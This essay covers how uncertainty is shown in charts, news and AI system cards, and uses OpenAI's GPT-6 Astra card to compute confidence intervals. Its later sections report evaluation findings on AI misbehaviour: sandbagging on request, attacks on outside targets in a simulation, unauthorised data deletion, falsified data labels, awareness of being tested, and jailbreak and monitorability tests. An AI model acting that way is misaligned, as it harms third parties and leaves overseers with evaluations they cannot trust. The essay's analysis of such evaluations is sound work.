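The lay participants read a chart and made the choice themselves. In a large organization, one person may analyse the evidence, another summarize it and a committee make the decision. For *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty in Research Synthesis*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2019) interviewed 11 researchers who prepared evidence for decisions in the US Navy, a university medical centre and a medical centre for veterans. The researchers' scepticism about the evidence conflicted with the need to give compelling recommendations to people who dislike uncertainty. An interval in a technical report might therefore never reach the person who makes the decision.

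An adviser's opinion can also outweigh a difference in estimated effects. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc asked policymakers to choose between programmes for raising school enrolment. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. In many AI comparisons, the margin is only a few points. It is unknown whether an AI committee would defer to an expert to the same extent.

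Discussion can also correct some mistakes. Vivalt and Coville cite work by Banuri and colleagues in which deliberation improved how policy professionals used evidence. One person on an AI release committee who understands the interval might be enough to prevent an error, and an experiment on people working alone would not show this effect.

A written policy can make it matter less whether each reader understands the interval. Suppose a developer's policy requires safeguards if the score exceeds 80%. A score of 70% does not trigger them, whatever its interval. If the policy requires safeguards when the top of the 95% interval exceeds 80%, a score of 70% triggers them with a standard error of 6 points, because the interval reaches 81.8%, but not with a standard error of 3 points, because the interval reaches only 75.9%. Under either policy, the rule determines whether the interval affects the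 outcome, and the committee only has to compare two numbers. This is a deduction from how such rules work, not an experimental result. Lay experiments would tell the developer more about whether people understand a rule's consequences when they write it than about how they apply it.

### When a skilled reader trusts a narrow interval

In most of the games used to test lay readers, the uncertainty shown was correct, so people who followed it more closely made better choices. An interval on an AI score usually leaves out error from the test set-up, so a skilled reader who takes it at face value can make a worse decision than one who distrusts it.

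The model in the earlier example scored 70% on a test with a threshold of 80%. With a standard error of 3 points, the chance that its true score exceeded the threshold was 0.04%, far below the 3.2% cutoff for adding safeguards. If the choice of set-up adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 points, the combined standard error is √(3² + 6²), or 6.7 points, and the chance rises to 6.8%. The developer should then add safeguards, but a reader who applied the decision rule perfectly to the published interval would decide against them. Even with an unlimited number of questions, the chance would fall only to 4.8%, which is still above the cutoff.

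The 6 points are an assumption, but there is evidence that errors the interval doesn't account for can be large. In Starace's comparison, changing the scaffold moved one model's score by at least 14 points. Arawjo demonstrates a similar problem with an AI judge. Its ratings had "substantial agreement" with people's, but statistical tests on its scores produced a result that looked highly significant and was entirely false. The hypothetical researchers in his example had taken sensible precautions, such as combining several judges and having two people rate a random sample of the answers. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people.

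Research outside AI suggests that expertise is not enough to remove the error that comes from the choice of analysis. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, researchers tested one hypothesis on the same data with 1,253 different statistical models. Small analytical decisions added up to large differences in the results, and results from researchers with more methodological expertise were no more consistent. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* adds that a researcher who tries several analyses and reports the most favourable one can greatly overestimate an effect. An ordinary confidence interval around the chosen result does not account for that selection.

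An AI developer who tries several scaffolds and publishes only the best score would create the same problem for readers who want to know how the model performs in ordinary use. On a dangerous-capability test, the score can instead be too low, because a scaffold that doesn't draw out the model's full ability makes the model look safer than it is. Publishing a score and interval for each scaffold or judge would let readers compare the differences between set-ups with the width of the intervals.

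## How often journalists show uncertainty, and why they leave it out

Charts for the general public rarely include intervals, even when the publisher specialises in data. Hullman (2019), in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, examined 612 charts in 121 articles published online in February 2019. She judged that 449 of them (73%) presented data meant for inference, such as a poll from which readers would draw conclusions about all voters. Only 14 charts showed any uncertainty, which is 3% of the 449, even though she counted plots of the raw data, which let readers see how much it varied, as well as intervals.

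### Counts of published charts

The 3% covers all six of Hullman's sources, two of which were news outlets: FiveThirtyEight, a site known for its election forecasts, and the Graphic Detail section of The Economist. The others were the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the OECD (an intergovernmental body that publishes economic statistics), the pollster Pew, and the Urban Institute, a think tank. Hullman gives only one total for all six, so the rate for the two news outlets may be higher or lower than 3%. For example, if they had published half of the 449 charts, including all 14 that showed uncertainty, their rate would have been 6%.

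If the charts were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the 3% estimate would run from about 2% to 5%. But there were about five charts per article, and charts in the same article probably have a similar style, so the interval should be wider.

Possin and Kinkeldey (2025), in *Charting Scenarios*, looked only at journalism. In about 900 articles from 17 German- and English-language outlets, published from January 2024 to April 2025, they found 75 charts that showed uncertainty. They don't report how many charts the articles contained, so their result can't be converted to a percentage like Hullman's. They found about one such chart for every 12 articles, similar to Hullman's one for every nine, but the comparison is rough because they also counted signs of uncertainty such as dashed lines and blurred areas. One researcher did all the classification, without a formal protocol.

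Journalists in this sample showed uncertainty most often in forecasts, which accounted for 30 of the 75 charts, while 14 concerned samples, such as opinion polls. AI benchmark scores are more like polls than forecasts, but neither count includes a separate figure for stories about AI.

Both counts leave out uncertainty that journalists express in words. A plain bar chart above a sentence about the margin of error would count as showing no uncertainty. This could matter a good deal, since 62% of the chart makers in a survey by Hullman had used text to warn readers that results might be uncertain.

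### What chart makers say

Hullman recruited 90 people for that survey through Twitter between December 2018 and May 2019. All of them regularly made charts for others, but apparently only nine of the 86 whose sector she lists, or about 10%, were journalists. The largest group worked in education and research. Fewer than half of the respondents said they made charts for the general public.

About three-quarters had shown uncertainty in at least one chart during the previous year, but few did so routinely. More than a third said that at most 10% of their charts showed it, and only a quarter said that at least half did. Nearly half had planned or tried to show uncertainty in a chart and then left it out. The most common reasons were:

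- not wanting to confuse or overwhelm readers (53 of 85 people, or 62%)
- having no access to information about the uncertainty (40, or 47%)
- not knowing how to calculate it (22, or 26%)
- not wanting the data to look questionable (15, or 17%)

Hullman presents these as reasons for leaving out uncertainty on particular occasions. But 85 people gave reasons, roughly twice as many as said they had left it out, so some were probably describing their general attitude. People who care about uncertainty may also have been more likely to respond, so Hullman avoids reading much into the exact percentages. The responses are better evidence of which reasons exist than of how common each one is among journalists.

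The fear of confusing people is partly justified, since many lay readers in experiments misread error bars. But people in the road-salting and bus experiments often made better decisions when they saw the uncertainty, so confusion is not a good reason to leave it out altogether.

Missing information is another obstacle, because a journalist who wants to print an interval usually depends on whoever produced the number to supply it. For a simple AI benchmark, a reporter could calculate a basic interval from the score and the number of questions, using the formula for proportions. That would not help the 26% who didn't know how to calculate uncertainty, and the formula gives the wrong interval for a test whose questions come in groups.

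Hullman also interviewed 13 influential designers, of whom five worked in journalism, five in industry and three as freelancers. About a third described cases in which their team had calculated or discussed uncertainty but published nothing about it. One journalist said colleagues resisted showing uncertainty because they would have to help write labels explaining it. Another journalist, asked what would help most, wanted better ways to put uncertainty into words. A designer in industry worried about publishing an interval that turned out to be wrong. None of the designers raised the opposite risk, that a number without an interval might look more precise than it is.

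### Why omission seems reasonable

More than half of the survey respondents agreed that it is important to always present uncertainty with data, yet many of them usually leave it out. Lack of time or skill can't fully explain this. One designer in industry had statistical training and worked with statisticians, but never explicitly showed uncertainty and could not give a satisfying reason.

Hullman argues that leaving out uncertainty has become a norm, and that shared beliefs make it seem sensible. Designers think of a chart as a way to deliver a message, or "signal". They believe the work behind the chart guarantees that the message is sound, because scientists have tested the result and the journalist has checked the data. One journalist said it was part of the job to make sure that information was "not so iffy" that readers would need to see the uncertainty. Designers also assume that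 readers trust this work without seeing it.

Hullman found several versions of the belief that showing uncertainty can only interfere with a message that is already sound. Some designers feared a wide interval would show that the data did not support the message at all. Others thought showing uncertainty would distract readers or make them work harder. An interval could also prompt readers to ask how the designer got the numbers, which some designers did not feel ready to explain. One freelancer thought too much detail about methods could even make readers suspect the author was hiding something.

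These beliefs conflict. Designers should have little to fear from questions about a sound analysis, and they don't need to work so hard at making the message convincing if readers accept whatever they see. Many designers also judged whether a pattern was real by looking at the chart, even though they thought the chart only presented a result that someone else had already established.

Leaving out uncertainty may also discourage others from showing it. One person in the survey said that politicians would not accept charts with uncertainty because other analysts never show it, which makes an honest chart look less valid. A journalist at a large news publication joked that "we only show it when we want to conclude the opposite". If the joke is partly true, readers could come to read an interval as a sign of an unusually weak result, when it may only mean that the author was more open.

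Hullman argues that when a chart doesn't show uncertainty, readers guess how much the values vary and use that guess to judge whether a difference is large. Suppose a chart shows one AI model at 74% and another at 71%. A reader who assumes that scores vary by about 1 point from test to test will see a clear winner, while one who assumes 5 points will see a virtual tie. An interval gives both readers the same information, so their conclusions should differ less.

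Hullman did not test this argument on readers, and it concerns whether readers agree with each other, not whether they are right. In Hofman and colleagues' boulder experiment, people who saw the same confidence intervals were still wrong on average. Hullman accepts that an interval helps less if it doesn't match the comparison the author had in mind.

### Deadlines, clutter and the headline

Most of Hullman's survey respondents were not journalists, so *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (Garro, Wisbar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct view of newsrooms. It describes a one-day workshop in Hamburg in May 2025 with 11 data journalists from seven newsrooms in Germany and Switzerland. The researchers chose people with experience of showing uncertainty, who probably do it more often than their colleagues. One workshop can't show how common each reason is for leaving out uncertainty,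 but the journalists described many of the same obstacles as Hullman's designers.

The journalists also described pressures more specific to news. Showing uncertainty takes extra time for calculation, design and explanation, so it is more common in large projects than in daily stories. Journalists, designers and editors may have to agree on it, and some newsrooms keep to what they have always done. A graphic that works on a full newspaper page may not work on a phone. The journalists often decided by intuition because they had little evidence about what readers understood. They judged whether a chart had worked by signs such as clicks and comments, which don't show whether readers understood the uncertainty.

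Some news teams leave uncertainty bands out of election poll charts that follow several parties over time, because the bands overlap so much that readers can hardly tell the parties' lines apart. Others play down uncertainty to protect the story's message. One team chose not to emphasise that the ranges for Germany's conservative Union and far-right AfD overlapped, because it wanted to show that the Union was ahead.

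Suppose a poll of 1,000 people puts the Union at 28% and the AfD at 24%. The 95% intervals run from about 25% to 31% and from 21% to 27%, so they overlap. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether the Union is ahead, so we need the interval around the difference. A voter who chooses one party can't choose the other, which widens that interval, whereas the paired comparison of two AI models narrows it. The margin of error for the Union's lead is about 4.5 points, more than the lead itself. With a flat prior, the chance that the Union is ahead is still about 96%. The team's message would probably be true, but readers couldn't tell from a chart without the ranges that it might be false.

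The journalists still wanted to show uncertainty. They discussed printing the average first with the range in brackets, plotting each poll as a separate dot, and putting the details where interested readers could open them. They also thought readers could get used to a more complicated chart if it appeared regularly, as in a poll tracker. The bus experiment gives some support for this, since people's choices improved with practice when they used the best displays.

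They called for studies that compare charts with and without uncertainty. For *Uncertainty Visualization in Data Journalism*, Garro and Kinkeldey (2025) placed survey questions in an article about election polls in the German magazine Der Spiegel. Two-thirds of the 98 respondents found the uncertainty chart useful. This is limited evidence of how readers react, because readers who volunteer for such a survey are probably more interested than most, and people can find a chart useful without understanding it correctly.

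### Whether uncertainty costs trust

Several of the journalists in Hamburg feared that readers would take uncertainty as a sign of unreliable information. One of Hullman's interviewees suspected that showing uncertainty might have no effect on trust. Alberto Cairo, who writes about data graphics, wrote in *Why we don't visualize uncertainty* (2019) that this had not yet been tested.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

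The table combines the results of all four experiments. It gives the average change compared with a single figure, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| What the text added | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence about uncertainty, without numbers | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

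Readers noticed the range, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and had no significant effect on their trust in the people who produced it. The sentence without numbers reduced both kinds of trust more. The journalists' fear is therefore better founded for vague warnings than for intervals. This is a problem for newsrooms, because a vague warning is easier to write when the journalist has no interval to print.

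Van der Bles and colleagues then ran an experiment with a real news story. On 15 October 2019, visitors to the BBC News website saw one of three versions of an article reporting that UK unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. One version gave only the figure, another called it "an estimated 3.9%", and the third added "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly more uncertain, by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist did not differ significantly.

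The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, because with about 510 readers per version, the margin of error for a difference in trust in the statisticians was about 0.2 points. The readers also already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.3 out of 7 on average, so the result may not apply to more sceptical readers.

The BBC experiment also leaves open whether uncertainty weakens a story's message. The range included the earlier rate of 3.8%, which gave readers a reason to doubt that unemployment had risen, but the researchers did not ask whether readers still believed it had. An editor who worries about losing a clear headline would want to know that, as well as whether readers still trust the journalist.

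A later study supports the main findings, although three of the four original researchers also worked on it. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. Mentioning uncertainty without numbers lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12.

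Kerr and colleagues ran a second experiment with 2,309 people in the UK, using estimates of current deaths and forecasts of future deaths. Showing a range did not significantly change trust in either kind of figure or in its source. Neither experiment found that showing uncertainty increased trust. But Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

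Van der Bles and colleagues note that people who had not realised a figure was uncertain have good reason to trust it less once they know. A slight loss of trust in the figure is therefore not necessarily bad. Journalists have more reason to worry about losing readers' trust in the source, but in these experiments numerical ranges had little or no effect on it.

Readers seemed to respond more to whether uncertainty was shown than to how large it was. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, or changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot", and found no significant difference in how uncertain the figure seemed. They suggest that people could not tell whether a range was wide without something to compare it with. Vivalt and Coville found that officials also paid too little attention to the width of an interval. A newspaper could therefore print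 an interval without losing much trust, but still leave many readers unsure whether the figure was precise.

None of these experiments used AI scores, but they tested two formats that a report on AI could use. In a text about unemployment, giving the uncertainty as "±99,000" lowered trust in the figure by about a third of a standard deviation, while giving it as a range in brackets did not lower trust significantly. In the next experiment, on migration, neither format lowered trust significantly. Writing a score as "65% (56% to 74%)" may therefore be slightly less likely to lower trust than "65% ± 9", and readers don't have to calculate the range themselves.

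## How often AI reports give intervals

No published audit appears to have counted intervals in AI developers' charts the way Hullman did for charts from news outlets and statistical agencies. The closest audits covered statistical tests in research papers, reporting practices in three system cards, and missing details in a large collection of published scores.

### What the audits counted

In *Measuring what matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers on benchmarks. Only 16% of those papers ran any statistical test, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. The share that reported intervals could be higher or lower, because a paper can report an interval without running a test, or a p-value without an interval. The figure also covers research papers, not the documents developers use to present new models.

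In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. The cards, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of the time. Two of the researchers usually rated each test separately before all three settled on a rating, and the companies had a chance to object.

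All three cards included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for this test, but it left out the scores of human experts, which OpenAI's card for o3 and Anthropic's card for Opus 4 included. No card therefore showed readers both how precise the model's score was and how it compared with experts' scores.

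Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart of six chemical and biological tests. The combined chart showed Gemini ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

Google DeepMind gave intervals but did not report more fully in general. For any one test, its card met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even partially. The highest figure for Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test in the o3 card. The criterion on uncertainty also asks for the number of runs, so even a complete set of ratings would not show exactly how often developers give intervals.

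An interval would not have revealed that the easier format of the virology test in the o3 card might be hiding a difference between models. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later required models to pick out every correct statement. In that format, Reed and colleagues report 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. With 322 questions, the number in the current version, the margin of error on a score of 59% is about 5 points, so an interval would have shown only that the models might differ by several points.

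A much larger audit covers reporting in general. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. None of their three main findings is a rate of interval reporting:

- For 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer.
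- For the typical benchmark, the available documentation filled only 10.7% of the fields in the researchers' reporting scheme.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks.

Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases (52%). Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this check ignores sampling variance. If the threshold is 5 percentage points, a difference of two answers exceeds it on a 30-question test, and that could easily happen by chance. On a 2,000-question test, the results would have to differ by more than 100 answers, which would almost certainly mean that the organizations had tested the model differently. The 52% therefore includes both chance differences and real ones, and intervals would help to separate them.

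### Where OpenAI prints intervals

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives confidence intervals for some results but not others. OpenAI published the card in September and later added results for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. One company's card can't establish how often the industry reports intervals, but it shows which kinds of result come with them and what a reader can do when they are missing.

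The clearest intervals are in a table on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model despite its training to refuse. Each score is the percentage of attacks the model resisted, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets. On cyberattack prompts, the two new models, Astra at 91.5% (88.4 to 94.4) and Luna at 87.5% (83.8 to 90.5), clearly did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.0% (53.9 to 64.1).

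It is harder to tell whether Astra is better than Luna. If the two scores came from separate samples, the interval for the difference would be 4.0 points plus or minus about 4.5, which includes zero. But OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of prompts, so a paired interval would probably be narrower and might exclude zero. A reader would need the results for individual prompts to calculate it.

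The width of an interval also gives a rough idea of the size of the test. A margin of 5.1 points around 59.0% implies about 360 independent prompts, because

n = 1.96² × 0.59 × 0.41 / 0.051² ≈ 360

AI models wrote these prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The interval shows how much the result might change with more prompts from the same attackers, but not how Astra would perform against a different kind of attack.

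The card's table of health scores gives no intervals and uses brackets for other figures. OpenAI lists Astra's result on HealthBench Professional, a test for clinical uses, as "64.7 (68.2, 3185)". The main figure is adjusted for the length of the answers, and the brackets hold the unadjusted score and the average length in characters. The heading explains this, but a reader who had just seen brackets used for intervals in the jailbreak table could easily be confused. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it had set up the test incorrectly, an error that a sampling interval would not have covered.

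Error bars appear in a section on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. According to the caption, the bars are 95% Wilson intervals and the model answered each question three times. Most captions give less information, but this one still leaves unclear whether the calculation used 400 questions or 1,200 answers. The margin around 68.9% would be 4.5 points with 400 questions and 2.6 with 1,200 answers. If the model usually gives the same answer each time, as in Zhou and colleagues' programming tests, the wider margin is more accurate for new questions.

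The same ambiguity matters more in a second sandbagging test, which used 50 software tasks with three attempts at each. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 13 points if each task counts as one independent result, and about 8 if all 150 attempts are independent.

Elsewhere OpenAI gives the conclusion of a statistical test without the underlying numbers. Astra did worse than its predecessor at handling hateful requests that combined text and images, and OpenAI reports that the drop "is not statistically significant". It makes similar statements about GPT-6 Sol on extremism and GPT-6 Luna on self-harm among users under 18. But it reports Astra's gain of 1.3 points on the main HealthBench test without mentioning significance. A journalist in Hullman's interviews joked about showing uncertainty only "when we want to conclude the opposite", and OpenAI's reporting here resembles that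 practice.

OpenAI also uses uncertainty to discount good results, as well as to excuse bad ones. In its tests of monitorability, a second AI model reads Astra's written reasoning and tries to detect particular behaviour. Astra scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of these tests when its reasoning was long. OpenAI concluded that neither difference was a meaningful improvement, partly because one test had large error bars and few examples. It also left out results with too few examples to be reliable, such as those with fewer than three instances of the behaviour in certain tests.

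### Biology scores and their thresholds

OpenAI uses four tests to help decide whether a model has "High" biological capability, meaning it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. For each test, the text of the card gives the number of questions, the score and an indicative threshold, but no interval.

Astra refused some of the questions because of its safety training, so OpenAI gives two scores. One counts only correct answers, and the other also counts refusals as correct to give a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the number of questions, assuming the questions are independent.

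| Test | Questions | Threshold | Correct answers only | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% (50% to 61%) | 63.1% (58% to 68%) |
| ProtocolQA, on published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% (33% to 51%) | 45.4% (36% to 55%) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% (51% to 74%) | 90.0% (80% to 95%) |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% (41% to 56%) | 63.5% (56% to 71%) |

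For the virology test, the interval makes no difference, because it lies entirely and far above the threshold whichever score the reader uses. ProtocolQA is less clear, because both scores are below the threshold but the interval for the higher one just reaches it. Assuming a normal curve and a flat prior, the chance that the true score exceeds 54% is about 3.6%, slightly above the 3.2% cutoff in the earlier safeguards example.

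The ProtocolQA calculation depends on the number of runs. The card gives a score of 41.36%, which a single run with each answer marked right or wrong could not produce, because 44 correct answers out of 108 would give 40.74% and 45 would give 41.67%. OpenAI therefore probably averaged several runs, which would narrow the interval. If averaging narrowed it as much as unlimited runs did for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' data, the chance of exceeding the threshold would be about 2%, below the cutoff. Whether the chance was above or below the cutoff did not affect OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High, because Astra was above the threshold on the other three tests once refusals counted as correct.

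On the tacit-knowledge test, how refusals are scored affects the result more than sampling error does. Counting them as correct adds 27 points, more than twice the margin of error on either score. The interval for the lower score is entirely below the 80% threshold, while the interval for the higher score starts at almost exactly 80%. A reader who had the intervals but didn't know about the refusals could be confident either that the model falls below the threshold or that it reaches it.

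TroubleshootingBench has three related questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures. If a model always got all three questions on a procedure right or all three wrong, the test would contain only 52 independent results. The interval around 48.4% would then run from 35% to 62%, which includes the 36.4% threshold. The real interval is probably wider than the one in the table and narrower than this one, but readers can't calculate it without the individual answers.

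The thresholds are estimates too, and an interval around the model's score does not account for their uncertainty. OpenAI set the threshold for TroubleshootingBench at the 80th percentile of 12 experts with doctorates, meaning the score that 80% of such experts would not exceed. If the 12 were a random sample, the chance that all of them scored below the true 80th percentile would be 0.8¹², or 6.9%. Even the range from the lowest expert score to the highest would therefore miss the true value more than 5% of the time, so 12 scores are too few to give a standard 95% interval for the threshold. The threshold for ProtocolQA comes from 19 experts and the one for the virology test from 36.

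GPT-6 Sol came closer to a threshold than Astra did. It scored 79.2% on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, about half a question short of the 80% threshold. The 95% interval runs from about 67% to 88%, so the test provides almost no evidence about which side of the threshold the model's true score is on. OpenAI lists the score next to the threshold without an interval. It treated GPT-6 Sol as High as well.

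For the more serious "Critical" level, readers often can't work out an interval from the number of questions alone. In one test, Astra predicted how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell would assemble. OpenAI measured a rank correlation of 0.528 between the predictions and laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600. A standard approximation for correlations gives an interval of about 0.48 to 0.57 if the variants are independent, but variants of one protein probably aren't fully independent. The interval also leaves out how much the predictions would change if Astra tried again.

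Another Critical test scored predictions of whether coronaviruses can enter cells, using a composite metric that OpenAI devised. A reader would need the individual predictions to calculate an interval. OpenAI reports a score of 0.42 for the standard version of Astra and 0.45 for a version without its usual refusals. Both are so far below the threshold of 0.75 that only a very wide interval would reach it.

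### Recovering an interval from a count

When a report gives both the number of events and the number of runs, a reader can quickly calculate an interval. The Astra card gives both numbers for a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the task, including trying to get harmful code into other people's software. Other AI models simulated every system, so nobody was harmed.

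The rate is 60/499, or 12.0%. Its standard error is

√(0.120 × 0.880 / 499) = 1.46 percentage points

and 1.96 times that is 2.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 15%. Wilson's method gives almost the same range.

When UK AISI stated more explicitly that internet access was not allowed, Astra still attacked in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. The simple formula gives an interval from −0.2% to 1.0%, but a rate can't be negative. Wilson's method gives 0.1% to 1.4%. The top of that range is far below 9%, the bottom of the range for the less explicit instruction, so the clearer instruction almost certainly reduced the attacks in the simulation.

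Both intervals assume that the runs were independent. They would not be if UK AISI had repeated a small number of scenarios many times, since some scenarios probably tempt the model more than others. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike runs of the same scenario are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Suppose the 499 runs came from ten scenarios with about 50 runs each, and ρ was 0.1. The standard error would be 2.4 times as large, and the interval would run from about 5% to 19%. A developer could therefore help readers by printing the number of separate scenarios as well as the number of runs.

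The 9% to 15% interval describes how often Astra would attack in more simulations of this kind, but no sampling interval can show how closely the simulation resembles real use. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI could not say how much this affected its behaviour.

The same approach works for comparisons. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for the older model. OpenAI summarizes this as 53% fewer flags. With such rare events, almost all the uncertainty comes from the two small counts and not from the large number of tasks. For the ratio of the counts, 34/73 or 0.47, the standard error on a logarithmic scale is approximately

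√(1/34 + 1/73) = 0.21

This gives a 95% interval for the reduction of about 30% to 69%. In a similar comparison, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags and the older model 66, a reduction of 36% with an interval of about 6% to 57%. Both new models probably misbehave less on these tasks. But the intervals are too wide to establish that Astra improved more than GPT-6 Sol, which a reader might conclude from the 53% and 36% alone. The intervals also don't account for any mistakes by the monitor.

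A percentage is much less useful without the number of runs, especially when it is zero. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorized to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. If Astra had no violations in 100 runs, the top of the Wilson interval would be 3.7%, and if it had none in 1,000 runs, the top would be 0.4%. A reader who knows only the percentage can't tell these cases apart, although they could lead to different decisions about how closely to supervise the model.

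In the system card, OpenAI warns that a rate of zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. The test involved only two planted targets, and an interval can't account for that limit. But readers also need the number of runs to judge how rare the behaviour is within the test.

### Outside evaluators

The Astra card includes results from several outside organizations, which vary as much as OpenAI's own sections in whether they give intervals. OpenAI may have published less than these organizations gave it.

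Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, supplied the most useful counts. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (an interval of about 0.11% to 0.27%), compared with 36 of 100 (27% to 46%) for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's interval is far wider because Apollo ran it only 100 times, but this hardly matters because the two rates are so far apart. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data could cause harm, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper limit of 0.02%. Apollo put little weight on the low rates, partly because Astra often showed that it knew it was being tested.

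Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 9 of 10 long cyberattack exercises at least once and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6. If the exercises are treated as a sample of similar ones, the interval is 60% to 98% for Astra and 31% to 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's larger test, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, is better evidence of a difference between the models.

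Some of the published SecureBio results are single decimals. For example, Astra reached a "new high" of 0.728 on a test of evading DNA order screening, compared with 0.726 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without an interval or the number of items, a reader has no reason to treat the 0.002 lead as an improvement.

UK AISI gave a 95% interval, labelled on its chart, for its estimate of Astra's time horizon in mathematics. A model's time horizon is how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time, in this case without writing out any reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI calculated Astra's interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the results and recalculating the estimate. It warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, which would make the estimate too high even if the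 interval was narrow.

Evaluators that publish on their own websites also vary in how they report uncertainty. Arawjo praises METR, a nonprofit known for measuring time horizons, for using clearly labelled 95% confidence intervals, though he finds the bars almost too faint to see. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, draws standard errors but labels them in only two views of its interactive chart. Scale AI, which runs several leaderboards, gives a "±" figure without defining it, and labels it only as a "range" on its full leaderboard. Miller noted that Chatbot Arena was already reporting its uncertainty in 2024.

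Outside evaluators seem to disclose more than developers about how they ran a test. Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairs of models and benchmarks with results from both a developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, which is still low, while the developers' entries contained none. Those settings don't include intervals, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about how the two groups report uncertainty.

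### Standard errors in place of intervals

Arawjo observed in 2026 that when AI developers draw error bars at all, the bars almost always show standard errors. He cites Google DeepMind's results for a mathematics system as one example. Standard-error bars are about half as wide as 95% intervals and contain the true value only about 68% of the time.

The jailbreak results in the Astra card show how much the choice between 95% intervals and standard errors could matter. On cyberattack prompts, the 95% intervals for Astra and Luna overlap between 88.4% and 90.5%. If OpenAI had drawn standard errors instead, Astra's error bar would have run from about 90% to 93% and Luna's from about 86% to 89%, with no overlap.

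Arawjo's "almost all" is an informed impression, not a systematic count. He based it on error bars he had noticed, many of them on social media over the previous month. He also wrote that METR's was the only report he had come across with 95% confidence intervals as error bars. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had already included labelled confidence intervals in 2025, and OpenAI's card for Astra has since included 95% intervals. Standard errors may still be the most common choice, but at least two major developers have sometimes reported confidence intervals, as he recommends.

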